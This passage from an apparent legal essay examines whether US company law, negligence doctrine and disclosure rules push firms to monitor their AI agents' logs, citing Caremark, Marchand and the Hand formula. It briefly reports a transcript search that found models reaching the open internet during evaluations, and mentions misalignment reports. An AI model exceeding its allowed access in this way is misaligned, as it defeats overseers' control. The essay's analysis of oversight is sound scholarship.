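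More auditors may follow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies that Anthropic signed in September 2026. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as one to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", which seems to leave each company and its auditor to negotiate what the auditor may read. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the pledge may not bring new assessors to OpenAI.

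### Directors who have to keep themselves informed

Delaware company law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and a large share of other American companies, gives directors a limited duty to monitor the company. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid large sums over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The state's supreme court later confirmed that directors break this duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

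*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker in Texas, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass such results on. A shareholder sued the directors and senior managers. The supreme court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

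The shareholder had used a legal right to inspect Blue Bell's records, and relied heavily on how little the board's minutes recorded about food safety. The missing discussion counted against the directors, whereas Rule 37(e) does not penalise a company for records it never made. A board therefore cannot count on a lack of reports about its company's agents to protect it.

An AI developer whose directors never hear what its agents do looks rather like Blue Bell, but the distributor does not, because an agent that pays for bolts has little bearing on whether the company obeys the law. Delaware judges are reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers had used its product to break into customers' systems. The plaintiffs said that the board had heard almost nothing about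 cybersecurity, but they had not shown that the company broke a law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

California's SB 53 may supply the missing illegality for the largest developers, because it requires them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor its internal agents, and its directors ignore repeated reports that the monitoring does not work, a shareholder could argue that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. No court appears to have considered such a claim.

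The judge in *Caremark* called directors' liability for failing to oversee their company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Damages normally go to the company, not to the people it harmed. The duty also concerns reports to the board, so directors can satisfy it without anyone examining a particular agent run. Articles 26 and 72 of the EU's AI Act come closer to requiring such examination, but only for high-risk systems.

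### What a reasonable company would check

Negligence law applies to far more companies. It asks whether somebody took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a phone call to confirm new bank details costs $10 of a clerk's time, and one change in 500 is a forgery. With $180,000 at stake, P × L is $360. On these invented figures, the distributor should have made the call.

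A company cannot always defend itself by showing that nobody else takes a particular precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. As monitoring software gets cheaper, a court could apply the same reasoning to a company that lets an agent work unmonitored.

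Negligence law gives companies a better reason to monitor agents than any preservation rule does. But it works through fear of liability, and courts apply it only after harm has occurred. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the supplier would rely mainly on its contract. Negligence matters more where an agent controls machinery or gives medical advice.

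### Cheap to read, risky to know

Monitoring an agent later from its stored logs is much cheaper than it used to be. Suppose a company's agent completes 100 runs a day of 200,000 tokens each. One run is about 150,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute ten hours. Reading a whole year of runs would take 365,000 hours, a year's work for more than 180 full-time employees. An AI model that charges $1 per million tokens could read all 7.3 billion tokens for $7,300.

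Anthropic has done this on a much larger scale. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. The search was possible only because the transcripts still existed, and at one minute per transcript, people would have needed about eight million hours to read them all.

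The distributor could do something similar on 10 March by searching its stored runs for other changed account numbers. A legal hold would help indirectly, by stopping the deletion of relevant runs during the search. Premise seven is most plausible in this form, because the search might prevent the next payment. But the hold does not require the search, and with a 30-day retention setting the search could go back only to 8 February.

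The distributor's lawyers might see a danger in searching. Suppose the search finds three other runs in which the agent accepted new bank details without checking them, but the accounts were genuine and nobody lost anything. If the distributor leaves the agent unchanged and a forger succeeds in June, the search results will prove that the distributor knew about the weakness. In a case about a physical injury, such proof could help to justify punitive damages. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw in a product it has already sold may also have to warn its customers.

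Early internet companies faced the same problem. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication on its service, because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the publication said. In 1995 a state court in New York treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened its users' posts. Screening posts therefore increased a company's risk of liability. Congress removed that risk for most purposes in 1996, in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

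Ignorance protects a company less when it has logs on its own disks. Negligence depends on what a company should have known as well as what it did know, and it is hard to argue that a weakness was impossible to find when a search costs $7,300. In some areas of law, courts also treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. The US Supreme Court did so in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

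A developer can still benefit from not monitoring its agents where a legal duty begins with discovery. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it may never start for a developer that does not read its logs. A developer that does monitor may also have to give its written findings to an opponent in a lawsuit. After a 2019 data breach, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on the causes, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

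So far, fear of what they might find has not stopped the largest developers from looking for misalignment in their models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for investigating and disclosing it in September 2026, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. These companies have strong reasons to look, since they want to find faults before they release a model, while an industrial distributor has weaker ones. Searching its logs probably reduces a distributor's liability overall if it is willing to fix what it finds, because this prevents losses and shows reasonable care, but if it doesn't intend to change anything, the search mostly produces evidence against it.

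Legislators can change companies' incentives to search without requiring them to do so. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but expressly does not require them to search for it. It also shields them from most lawsuits over these reports. Many services search anyway, and the national clearinghouse received more than 20 million reports in 2024. American law has no general equivalent for a company that searches its agents' logs and reports a dangerous run.
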